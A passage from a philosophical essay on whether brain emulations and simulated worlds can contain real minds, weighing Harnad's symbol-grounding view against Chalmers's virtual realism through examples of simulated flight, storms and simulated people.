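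Harnad's engineers also differ from people who copy brains in that they know why their plane flies, because they wrote the aerodynamics into the program. Researchers who built an emulation from a scan of a woman's brain might be able to predict what she would say at breakfast tomorrow without understanding any better than before how people think of things to say.

### What is missing from a simulated flight

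The passenger argument makes the same point as the storm objection, using an aircraft instead of a storm. In 2012 Harnad added an especially simple example from geometry. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the shape of a circle exactly, but it isn't round. He thinks a simulation of thinking has the same limitation, and that we would see this at once if thinking were visible to anyone besides the thinker.

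Yudkowsky's warning also applies to the argument that simulated minds don't think because simulated planes don't fly. That argument relies on a resemblance, so it is only as strong as the similarity between flying and thinking.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, denies that simulated minds are like simulated flight. He doesn't count flying as an organisational property. In his example, an aeroplane moved to the ground is no longer flying, even though all its parts are still connected as they were. Flying is a relation between a body and the air around it, so any definition of flight has to mention the air, or at least something outside the aircraft.

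A simulated aircraft would therefore fail to fly even if the computer contained everything that a real aircraft contains. So we can't use its failure to judge whether a simulation leaves out what is inside the original. If having a mind depends only on what is inside a person, flight is the wrong example for the passenger argument. We have to ask whether thinking, like flying, is a relation to something outside, and the answer seems to differ between kinds of mental activity.

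A woman who adds 48 and 36 in her head gets 84 whether she is in bed or on a train, and there don't have to be 84 of anything nearby. Hayes and Ford recall that when Pascal described his calculator in the seventeenth century, European academics were astonished that a machine could do arithmetic, which few people could do at the time. They didn't need to check the machine's surroundings to see that it had done the arithmetic. Harnad would say that numerals mean something to the woman because she once put apples together with other apples. She doesn't need the apples now in order to add, though he may be right that she needed them to learn what numbers are.

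Seeing a cup is much more like flying. A woman can see a cup only if there is a cup and light from it reaches her eyes. If she hallucinates one, however vividly, she doesn't see a cup. Harnad says that computation alone cannot sense, just as it cannot fly or digest. Chalmers agrees that some mental states depend on the surroundings, and gives knowledge as an example. If a woman knows that there is a cup on the shelf and someone takes it away without her noticing, she no longer knows it, although nothing in her head has changed. So an emulation without a camera sees no real cups, and the passenger argument is correct about seeing. But a living brain in a vat with no eyes attached doesn't see any cups either, so this limitation isn't specific to computers.

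Pain is the hardest of the three. Someone who has lost a foot can feel a cramp in the missing toes. The pain is real even though the toes are gone, so pain doesn't seem to require anything outside the brain to be as it appears. In this respect pain is like adding and unlike flying.

That isn't enough to show that an emulation could be in pain. A kettle's temperature is not a relation between the kettle and anything else, but a simulated kettle stays at the temperature of the computer. Temperature depends on what the kettle's material is physically doing, and Chalmers accepts that a simulation doesn't reproduce it. Harnad's furnace, which he also uses in 2012, is therefore a better example for his side than his aircraft. He thinks feeling may be a physical property like heat, though not necessarily one that only biological tissue can have. Chalmers thinks it is an organisational property,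 like the ability to multiply. Flight can't help us choose between these views, because the reason a simulated flight isn't real flight applies to neither heat nor multiplication.

### Answering the wrong argument

Suppose a woman's brother wants to have their dying father's brain scanned and emulated. She says the emulation would feel nothing, since a simulated aircraft carries nobody anywhere. He replies that aircraft fly without feathers. That is true, but she never claimed that a mind needs neurons, and she might accept that a silicon robot could be in pain. Her doubt was about simulations, and an aircraft without feathers is still a real aircraft. To answer her, he would have to explain why feeling is more like adding than like flying or heating.

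Next he says that the emulation would give them the same advice about selling the house that their father would have given. This time she replies that simulated aircraft carry nobody. But his claim is about behaviour, and the advice would be just as useful if nobody felt anything while giving it. She should have asked how he knows the copy is accurate, or what it would do if they asked about something the scan had missed.

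A well-known joke contains the same mix-up. Boing Boing (2010) quoted a satire in which learned birds dismiss the possibility of "Strong A.F.", or artificial flight. The birds admit that gliding machines are useful, but say they are a long way from reproducing the millions of cells in a wing. To succeed by their standard, a machine must pass the "Tern Test", named after the pioneer Alan Tern, by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. The joke works well against anyone who insists that a thinking machine must copy the brain cell by cell. But "Strong A.F." also echoes Searle's "Strong AI", and the joke is much weaker against him. He could agree that a glider flies and say that he was objecting to people who expected a description of a glider to fly.

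### A flight simulator with a pilot in it

Some of what happens in a flight simulator is real. Suppose a trainee has to fly due north at an airspeed of 100 knots in a 20-knot wind from the west. To stay on course, she has to point the aircraft into the wind by an angle whose sine is 20 ÷ 100, which is about 11.5°, so her heading should be roughly 348°. If the simulator's navigation computer shows this heading, it has found the right answer, and she could use it in a real aircraft in the same wind. But she hasn't actually travelled the 98 nautical miles she covered in an hour of simulated flight.

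A pilot also keeps her skill when she moves from the simulator to an aircraft. In an early trial, trainee pilots who spent eleven hours in a ground trainer needed nine fewer hours in the air, a saving of about 0.8 hours of flying for each hour on the ground. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, examined 8 earlier reviews and 26 experiments published between 2004 and 2018. They distinguish "true transfer" experiments, which train people in a simulator and test them in an aircraft, from "quasi-transfer" experiments, which use a simulator for the test as well. Only 10 of the 26 experiments used a real aircraft. The other 16 can show that pilots became better at flying the simulator, but not whether they became better at flying an aircraft.

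In one experiment with a real aircraft, Taylor, Talleur and colleagues gave 75 instrument pilots a proficiency check. A third took it on a device based on a personal computer, a third in a more elaborate training device, and a third in a light aeroplane. All of them then took a second check in the aeroplane, and the groups did not differ significantly. This is encouraging for simulators but not very strong evidence, because an experiment with 25 pilots in each group could easily miss a modest difference. Hayes and Ford make a similar complaint about the Turing test. They say psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by detecting no difference, because someone who looked harder might have found one.

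Simulated surroundings don't always have to be very realistic for a skill to carry over. Neal and colleagues describe a review of 13 military reports, several of which suggested that useful training might not require high fidelity or practising the whole task at once. Some reports found that performance improved for up to about 25 simulated missions and then levelled off.

A critic of machine minds can accept all of this. The trainee's skill is real because she is a real person, and she would also have learned something from a book. To go further, we need a case in which the learner is a program.

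Racing drones provide one. The Delft team trained its controller only in simulation, but it then steered a real drone well enough to beat human champions. The simulated laps were not real laps, yet the steering ability the controller acquired on them worked on real ones. In this respect, steering is like finding the right heading and unlike covering the distance.

Harnad could reply that the drone also needed a real camera and real motors, and that a brain may not divide as neatly into a computing part in the middle and sensors and muscles at the edges. He regards this as a question for experiment but thinks such a division unlikely, because he sees sensing and moving as most of what a brain does, all the way through. The drone shows that the division can work for one narrow skill, but unlike the brain, it had designers who planned the division.

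## Whether simulated surroundings make a simulation real from within

According to the passenger argument, a simulated aircraft carries nobody anywhere, which is true if the only possible passengers are outside the computer. But a programmer could add a simulated woman who boards the aircraft at one simulated airport and gets off at another, across a simulated ocean. If there is such a person, she would say that she had flown, even though nothing in the programmer's office has moved.

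### A storm with people in it

In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (Hofstadter, 1981), three students argue about whether a simulated hurricane is real. Chris, a physics student, objects that no wind tears the computer's memory apart and no rain floods the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground, who would feel the wind and rain as we do. The storm would be real to them, but we would need "computational glasses", a way of decoding the computer's memory, to see it.

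Chris replies that however wet the storm seems to simulated people, it isn't really wet. Sandy thinks Chris is looking at the wrong level, and that the damage is not in the wiring but in the structures that the memory encodes, where the values of many variables have changed drastically. Chris objects that this is a new kind of damage, and that anything could count as a hurricane if we looked at it the right way. Sandy agrees that we recognise hurricanes by their effects, since no storm has a "hurricane soul" at its centre.

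Chris has a point if people can choose how to decode the computer's states after the event. With enough freedom, somebody could read a hurricane into the ripples in a teacup, much as Putnam read a program into a rock. But a meteorologist fixes the decoding when she writes the program. If she then raises the simulated sea temperature, the decoded storm should get stronger, and she couldn't produce that result with a teacup. So the computer does contain an orderly pattern of causes and effects, whoever looks at it, though this doesn't settle whether the pattern is a storm.

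Pat, a biology student, has a better objection. Sandy has compared decoding the memory to listening to Morse code, where a radio amateur hears only dots and dashes but talks about the person at the other end. Pat replies that there really is a person at the other end, perhaps in Fiji, and the signals are like her shadow. There is no real storm behind the simulated hurricane. A brain emulation is slightly different, because the engineers scanned the brain of a woman who once existed. Its behaviour is good evidence that she did. But it doesn't show that anyone is there now, just as a recording of Morse code doesn't show that the operator is still at her key.

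Sandy finally admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but is unsure about a simulation of every atom. Sandy then turns to thought. Several billion physically different brains all think, so Sandy infers that thinking depends on an abstract pattern, and that anything with the same pattern would think too. Pat asks how we could tell that the pattern was the same. Sandy would use the Turing test, but Chris objects that it examines only outward behavior.

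Sandy's argument about the storm assumes that the simulated people have experiences and that a storm they experience as real is real for them. Searle would reject the first assumption, and making the weather more detailed gives him no reason to change his mind, because he thinks nobody in the simulation experiences it. The argument can't show that simulated people have minds, since it assumes that they do.

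The second premise also needs care, because a dreamer can feel soaked when no rain has fallen. A simulated storm, unlike a dreamed one, doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. It could flatten a simulated barn while all the simulated people were asleep, and they would agree about the damage in the morning. "Real for them" could therefore mean that the storm affects the things around them as our storms affect the things around us, which could be true even if nobody in the simulation felt anything.

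Sandy does show that the dry machine room settles nothing about simulated minds. The room would be dry if the simulated people felt the rain, and equally dry if they felt nothing. If M is the hypothesis that they have experiences and D is the observation that the room is dry, then

P(D | M) = P(D | not M) = 1

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, implies that observing D does not change the probability of M.

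### Two men in a pub

Harnad heard a more ambitious version from Chris Langton, an artificial life researcher. Langton imagined a program that contained the conditions on Earth when life began, along with the right evolutionary mechanisms. It might evolve invertebrates, then mammals, then people, and eventually Langton and Harnad having the same conversation they were having in a pub in Flanders. If the program ran faster than real time, the simulated pair would reach their conclusions first. Langton asked how Harnad could doubt that the simulated life was real, or even tell it apart from real life.

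In Hofstadter's storm, a programmer has to add the people, and a sceptic might suspect that she has only written down what people say when it rains. In Langton's version the people evolve, which is an improvement, but Harnad doesn't think it changes the answer. He accepts that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the program, but still regards the program as a symbolic oracle, like his simulated solar system.

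Harnad suspects that people find simulated life convincing because they tacitly imagine that living things have mental lives. If we leave minds out of it, he says, life is like any other physical phenomenon. A simulated bacterium burns no sugar, so if life requires metabolism, it isn't alive. Langton's story therefore combines a claim about life with a claim about minds. Harnad is much more convincing about life than about minds, where he again relies on the Chinese room.

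The simulated Harnad would also sit in the pub and deny that simulated people think, giving the same reasons with the same conviction. He would be mistaken about himself if simulated people do think, and would have no beliefs if, as the real Harnad holds, they don't. The real Harnad can still appeal to his own experience, but nobody else could tell from his confidence which of the two he was.

### Horses and dictionaries

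On Harnad's account, a machine would need real surroundings to have a mind. He starts from the problem of **grounding**, which *Harnad responds* describes as connecting symbols to what they are about without relying on an outside interpreter. Suppose a woman who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each character she looks up is defined by more characters, so she could carry on for ever without learning what any of them meant. But if somebody showed her a horse and the character for it, she would have somewhere to start.

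According to Harnad, a simulated horse wouldn't help the computer in the same way, because simulated surroundings only add more symbols, like extra entries in a dictionary. Contact with a real horse requires transduction. A real eye does this by converting light, whereas a simulated eye only turns numbers into other numbers.

In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, Harnad proposes the **Total Turing Test**, which includes this contact. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything people can do in the real world of objects and people. Its words must also fit its actions, so if it says the cat is on the mat, it should be able to find the cat.

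*Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* places this test on a scale:

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | Some fragment of human ability |
| T2 | Everything a person could do as a pen-pal |
| T3, the Total Turing Test | Everything a person can do with words and in the physical world |
| T4 | All of that, and the brain down to its molecules |

Harnad chooses T3. He thinks T2 demands too little, because it leaves the symbols ungrounded, and T4 demands too much, because we don't know which details of the brain matter. He also argues that natural selection could act only on what animals were able to do, so it could not distinguish between two creatures with the same abilities any more than we can. He admits that a robot could pass T3 without having a mind, but he would be willing to give human rights to any robot that passed.

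He applies the same view to large language models. In *Vector Grounding?*, he says that a model with nothing but text can't get beyond defining words by other words. A model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it could recognise and handle the things that a minimal set of its words referred to, and if its abilities came close to a person's.

Hayes (1993), in *Computers Don't Follow Instructions*, argues that grounding is much easier than this. He describes a digital camera that converts light into electric charge, lets the charge leak away at a fixed rate, and counts the ticks of a clock until it has gone. If Q is the charge, r the rate at which it leaks and f the number of ticks per second, the count is

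N = fQ ÷ r

Brighter light leaves more charge, which produces a larger number without any interpreter having to decide that it should. Hayes concludes that a computer attached to this camera has beliefs about brightness that are firmly connected to the world, even if it stores them in software.

Harnad calls this kind of grounding trivial and denies that a camera has beliefs. He replies to Hayes that being connected to a transducer is different from being one. He hypothesizes that we largely are our sensory and motor surfaces and their "analog extensions", and that there is no thought without their activity. A general-purpose computer can't turn into a transducer by running a different program, so someone has to attach one.

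Dreams are a problem for this hypothesis unless the "extensions" reach well beyond the eyes and ears. Harnad could say that they do and that they stay active during sleep, but he would then have to say where they end. If they include most of the brain, his claim comes close to saying that thought requires brain activity, which few people would dispute.

### Unplugging a simulated robot

Powers (1993), in *A Grounding of Definition*, accepted that symbols must connect to something besides other symbols, but thought a virtual world could provide that connection. A simulated robot could learn there and then take a virtual version of Harnad's test against a human who had entered the same world. If the virtual world was accurate enough, the robot should also pass the Total Turing Test after engineers unplugged it from that world and plugged it into the real one. Powers expected the robot to fail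 eventually in practice, because the virtual world would be inaccurate somewhere, but he saw no obstacle in principle, since people also learn about the world from only a small part of it.

Harnad, replying to Powers, partly agreed. He accepted that a nearly omniscient programmer could in principle work out the complete blueprint for a real robot by testing simulated ones, but he held that only the robot built from that blueprint would be grounded. He also denied that engineers could unplug the simulated robot and plug it into the real world, any more than they could do this with a virtual planet.

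The Delft racing drone suggests that each of them was partly right, because its controller could move from the simulation to the real hall but its simulated propellers could not. A planet is a poor comparison for the controller because it has no part that takes in signals and sends out commands, and so nothing that could be moved in this way. It would be a good comparison for a brain only if a brain had no such part either. Harnad comes close to saying this when he says that we largely are transducers, while Powers assumes that a brain is more like the drone. They disagree about how brains work, and adding detail to the virtual world can't resolve that.

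Suppose the engineers connect the program to a real body at noon, and the signals from the real camera happen to match the ones the simulation was about to supply. The program runs and behaves just as it would have anyway. On Harnad's view, it becomes grounded at some point after the switch. This isn't very strange as a claim about meaning, since Putnam's story already suggests that two identical brains can think about different things. It is much stranger as a claim about feeling, because the robot might start to feel when somebody plugged in a cable and stop when the cable fell out, with no visible change in its behavior. Harnad could answer that feelings would belong to the whole robot, including its sensors, and that this robot didn't exist before noon. That position is consistent, but the robot's own reports would not help anyone check it.

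### How to get to Singapore

Hudson (2001), one of Harnad's students, asked him what real flying was in an email headed *Re: MacLennan*. Hudson imagined stepping into a virtual-reality booth that catered for all the senses. Inside, he sees an aeroplane overhead, a second booth, and a computer on a desk. The first simulation models every atom of this computer, which is running its own simulation of a plane. Both planes are only programs when viewed from outside the first booth, but from inside it the one overhead seems as real as any other, and it won't fly if its wings are the wrong shape. The plane on the desk computer is obviously a simulation to Hudson until he steps into the second booth, where it seems real too.

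The first simulation could also contain a man with a complete simulated body and brain, whom Hudson calls TimII. TimII should behave just as we do, and he would regard the plane overhead as real. Hudson concluded that whether something counts as real or simulated depends on one's "plane of awareness", and that we have no grounds for thinking ours is the original.

Harnad (2001), replying under the same heading, defined real flying as "The stuff that gets you to Singapore". He meant getting the real you to the real Singapore, whereas a booth only gives you the sensations of having gone there. He thought Hudson was confusing what a person can know with what is true. When Hudson steps into the booth, the computer looks different to him or disappears from view, but it is still the same computer running the same program.

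Harnad is clearly right about Hudson, who has a body in the booth. After a twelve-hour virtual flight, Hudson would open the door and find himself in the room he started from, however many booths he had entered in between. TimII is different because he has no other body outside. The simulated plane takes his simulated body to the simulated Singapore, so it isn't clear what he would be wrong about. Harnad answers that TimII consists of symbols that we can interpret as a man, but this depends on the Chinese room argument, which the trip to Singapore does not strengthen.

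Hudson may also be right that we can't prove we aren't in TimII's position, but it doesn't follow that flying is no different from sitting in a booth. Even if our whole world were a simulation, and Harnad were wrong about what Singapore is made of, a flight from Heathrow would still take him to the place he has always called Singapore, and a session in the booth would not.

### The same equations in a different material

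At the end of his 1993 paper, Harnad concedes that his objection applies only to systems that manipulate finite, discrete symbols. If a system obeyed the same differential equations as living things, he would regard it as synthetic life, which is real life made of unusual materials, rather than virtual life. He counts obeying an equation as physics and manipulating symbols as computation, so a digital computer that approximates the equations, however closely, is still only computing.

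If we take this literally, it concedes too much. The sinking aircraft in the earlier calculation returned to level flight with a time constant of about 0.44 seconds. A charged capacitor leaking through a resistor obeys an equation of exactly the same form. If v is the voltage, R the resistance and K the capacitance, then

v' = −v ÷ (RK)

With a resistance of 440,000 ohms and a capacitance of one millionth of a farad, RK is 0.44 seconds, so the voltage dies away just as the sinking speed did. Engineers once built analog computers on this principle. The circuit doesn't manipulate any symbols, but it is obviously not a synthetic aircraft. Harnad presumably means that the physical quantities must also be the same, so that a speed corresponds to a speed and not to a voltage.

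Even on this narrower reading, the concession could matter a great deal for brains, because voltage is one of the quantities neurons use. Suppose engineers built artificial neurons whose voltages obeyed the same equations as real neurons' voltages, with real currents flowing between them. These neurons might reproduce much of what a brain does using the same quantities, although the engineers would also have to account for the brain's chemistry. Harnad's argument, as he limits it, gives no reason to deny that such a brain could think. In his view, though, the same equations running on an ordinary laptop would still only describe a brain.

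Powers thinks the distinction between continuous and discrete is irrelevant. Real neurons aren't perfectly continuous either, because they work by exchanging ions and molecules, which come in whole numbers. He is right that continuity can't be what matters. Harnad could still say that an ion repels its neighbour, while the number that stands for an ion in a computer doesn't repel anything.

### Virtual kittens and virtual libraries

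Chalmers disagrees with Harnad about nearly all of this. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, unlike the objects in a story. Gandalf's staff exists only in fiction, but a sword in a virtual world is, roughly, a data structure that depends on processes in the computer's hardware.

One of his arguments is that virtual objects affect one another and give users experiences, and digital objects produce these effects, so virtual objects must be digital objects. Another is that we perceive whatever causes our perception. When somebody in a headset seems to see a sword, the cause is digital, so she perceives something digital. If she knows that she is in a virtual world, she need not be under any illusion.

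Chalmers counts only some virtual things as real things of the same kind. In the French translation, *Le virtuel et le réel*, a virtual library is a library, but a virtual kitten is probably not a kitten. Two friends who meet as animated figures in Second Life, an online virtual world, also have a real conversation. This fits the earlier distinction between storms and sums, because a computer can store and supply texts, as a library must, but a kitten has to be an animal.

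Chalmers goes further when he discusses people who have never lived anywhere else. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, argues that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true even if we had always lived in a simulation. He reasons as follows:

1. Our physical theories describe only the structure of the world.
2. If we are in an unsimulated universe, our physical theories are true.
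3. A simulation of that universe has the same structure.
4. Therefore, if we are in the simulation, our physical theories are still true.

Photons, for example, are whatever plays the role of photons in our theories. If we live in a simulation, something digital plays that role, so photons are digital and really exist. Harnad would reject the first and third steps. He thinks heat and motion are more than structure, and that the simulation has only a structure we can read into it.

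Chalmers uses the lesson of Twin Earth, that what a word refers to can depend on the speaker's surroundings, to explain how a virtual kitten can fail to be a kitten even though all our kittens might be digital. We use "kitten" for the sort of animal we grew up with, and someone who grew up in a simulation would use the same word for a digital creature. By the same reasoning, Chris and Sandy can both be right about Hofstadter's simulated hurricane. Chris speaks truly when he says the storm isn't wet, and a simulated person who came indoors dripping would also speak truly if she said "I'm wet", provided that she meant anything at all.

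In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) thinks that Chalmers makes it too easy for things to be real. He imagines a ten-year-old, Tina, who asks for a cat and gets a headset with a virtual cat that purrs when she strokes it. Her parents explain that, according to Chalmers, the virtual cat is a real object. Tina points out that the virtual galaxies and markets her father deals with every day in his work on scientific simulations must then be real too.

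Beisbart agrees with her. Scientists usually see simulated galaxies on a screen, but this makes no difference, since they could feed the same data into a headset without changing the simulation. If a galaxy became real only when somebody put the headset on, its reality would depend on being perceived, which a realist would not want. Beisbart finds it more plausible that the cat and the galaxies are parts of fictional models, and that the computer provides the descriptions. This is close to Dennett's account of the hurricane program.

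Chalmers could accept the galaxies fairly easily, since a digital galaxy need not shine or weigh anything. But Tina's example shows how little we learn about a thing by calling it a real digital object. A spreadsheet is one too, and nobody thinks it feels anything. In *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), Chalmers replied to Beisbart and other critics by saying more about what digital objects and data structures are. That could help explain what a virtual cat is made of, but not whether a simulated person feels the rain.

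Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual worlds and games always implement only some features of their originals. A programmer may give a virtual car working headlights but leave out the smell of petrol. The makers of an emulation would have much less choice about what to include, because they would try to copy everything that affects behaviour, but they still couldn't check whether they had included experience. Bucchioni and Declos (2023) argue that virtual objects consist partly of digital objects and partly of mental states. If so, a simulated city that no mind inhabited or observed would contain digital objects but no virtual streets, so the streets couldn't be what gave the inhabitants minds.

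Chalmers holds that simulated people can have minds, but he bases this on his argument about organisational properties, not on the claim that virtual objects are real. He also lists several things that might prevent most humanlike beings from being simulated, one of which is that conscious simulations are impossible, and says we can't know that any of them is true.

### Three ways to connect a brain

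The views are easier to compare across three arrangements. A simulated brain can live in a simulated world, as TimII does. A simulated brain can also control a real body, as an emulation connected to a robot would. Or a real brain can live in a simulated world, as Hudson does in his booth. The table assumes that every simulation is accurate and runs on an ordinary computer.

| View | Simulated brain, simulated world | Simulated brain, real body | Real brain, simulated world |
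|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No mind | No mind, because the program only receives more symbols | A mind |
| Integrated information theory | Probably no mind like the original's, because of the hardware | The same | A mind |
| Harnad | No mind, because nothing is grounded | He would credit the whole robot with a mind if it passed the Total Turing Test | A mind with deceived senses |
| Chalmers | A mind that perceives digital objects | A mind that perceives physical objects | A mind that perceives digital objects |

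None of these views implies that adding a simulated world gives a mind to a simulated brain that would otherwise lack one. For Searle and for integrated information theory, it makes no difference what the program is connected to. For Chalmers, the connection affects what the simulated person perceives and thinks about. Harnad believes surroundings could help determine whether a system has a mind, but only if they are real.

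A functionalist could still hold that simulated surroundings matter. She might think that a mind is a pattern of causes and effects running through the brain, the body and the world, and that the pattern can be made of anything. A bare emulation would then lack part of the pattern, and a simulated world would supply it. But dreamers and paralysed patients can remain conscious when much of the pattern is missing, which makes this view harder to defend. She could answer that they needed the missing parts only in the past, but then an emulation made from an accurate scan of an adult might not need a simulated world to have a mind.

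The three arrangements also show why getting to Singapore is a poor test for having a mind. An emulation with a robot body could board a plane and get there, but Hudson in his booth could not, though he certainly has a mind. So TimII's failure to get there doesn't show that he lacks one.

In practice, one of the first two arrangements can gradually turn into the other. Suppose a simulated woman telephones her real brother from her simulated house. Harnad would say she is still only a pen-pal, because only words get through. Then engineers connect a camera to her window so that she sees her brother's real garden, and later they give her a mechanical arm to water his tomatoes. Chalmers can say she had a mind all along and has begun to perceive different things.

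Harnad faces a harder decision, because she can now do many of the things that people do, but she can't walk. Some people can't walk either, and he doesn't doubt that they have minds. He advises building a machine with all our abilities first, and modeling disabilities only afterward. So whether he would credit her with a mind might depend on how another robot, with legs, had performed in the Total Turing Test.
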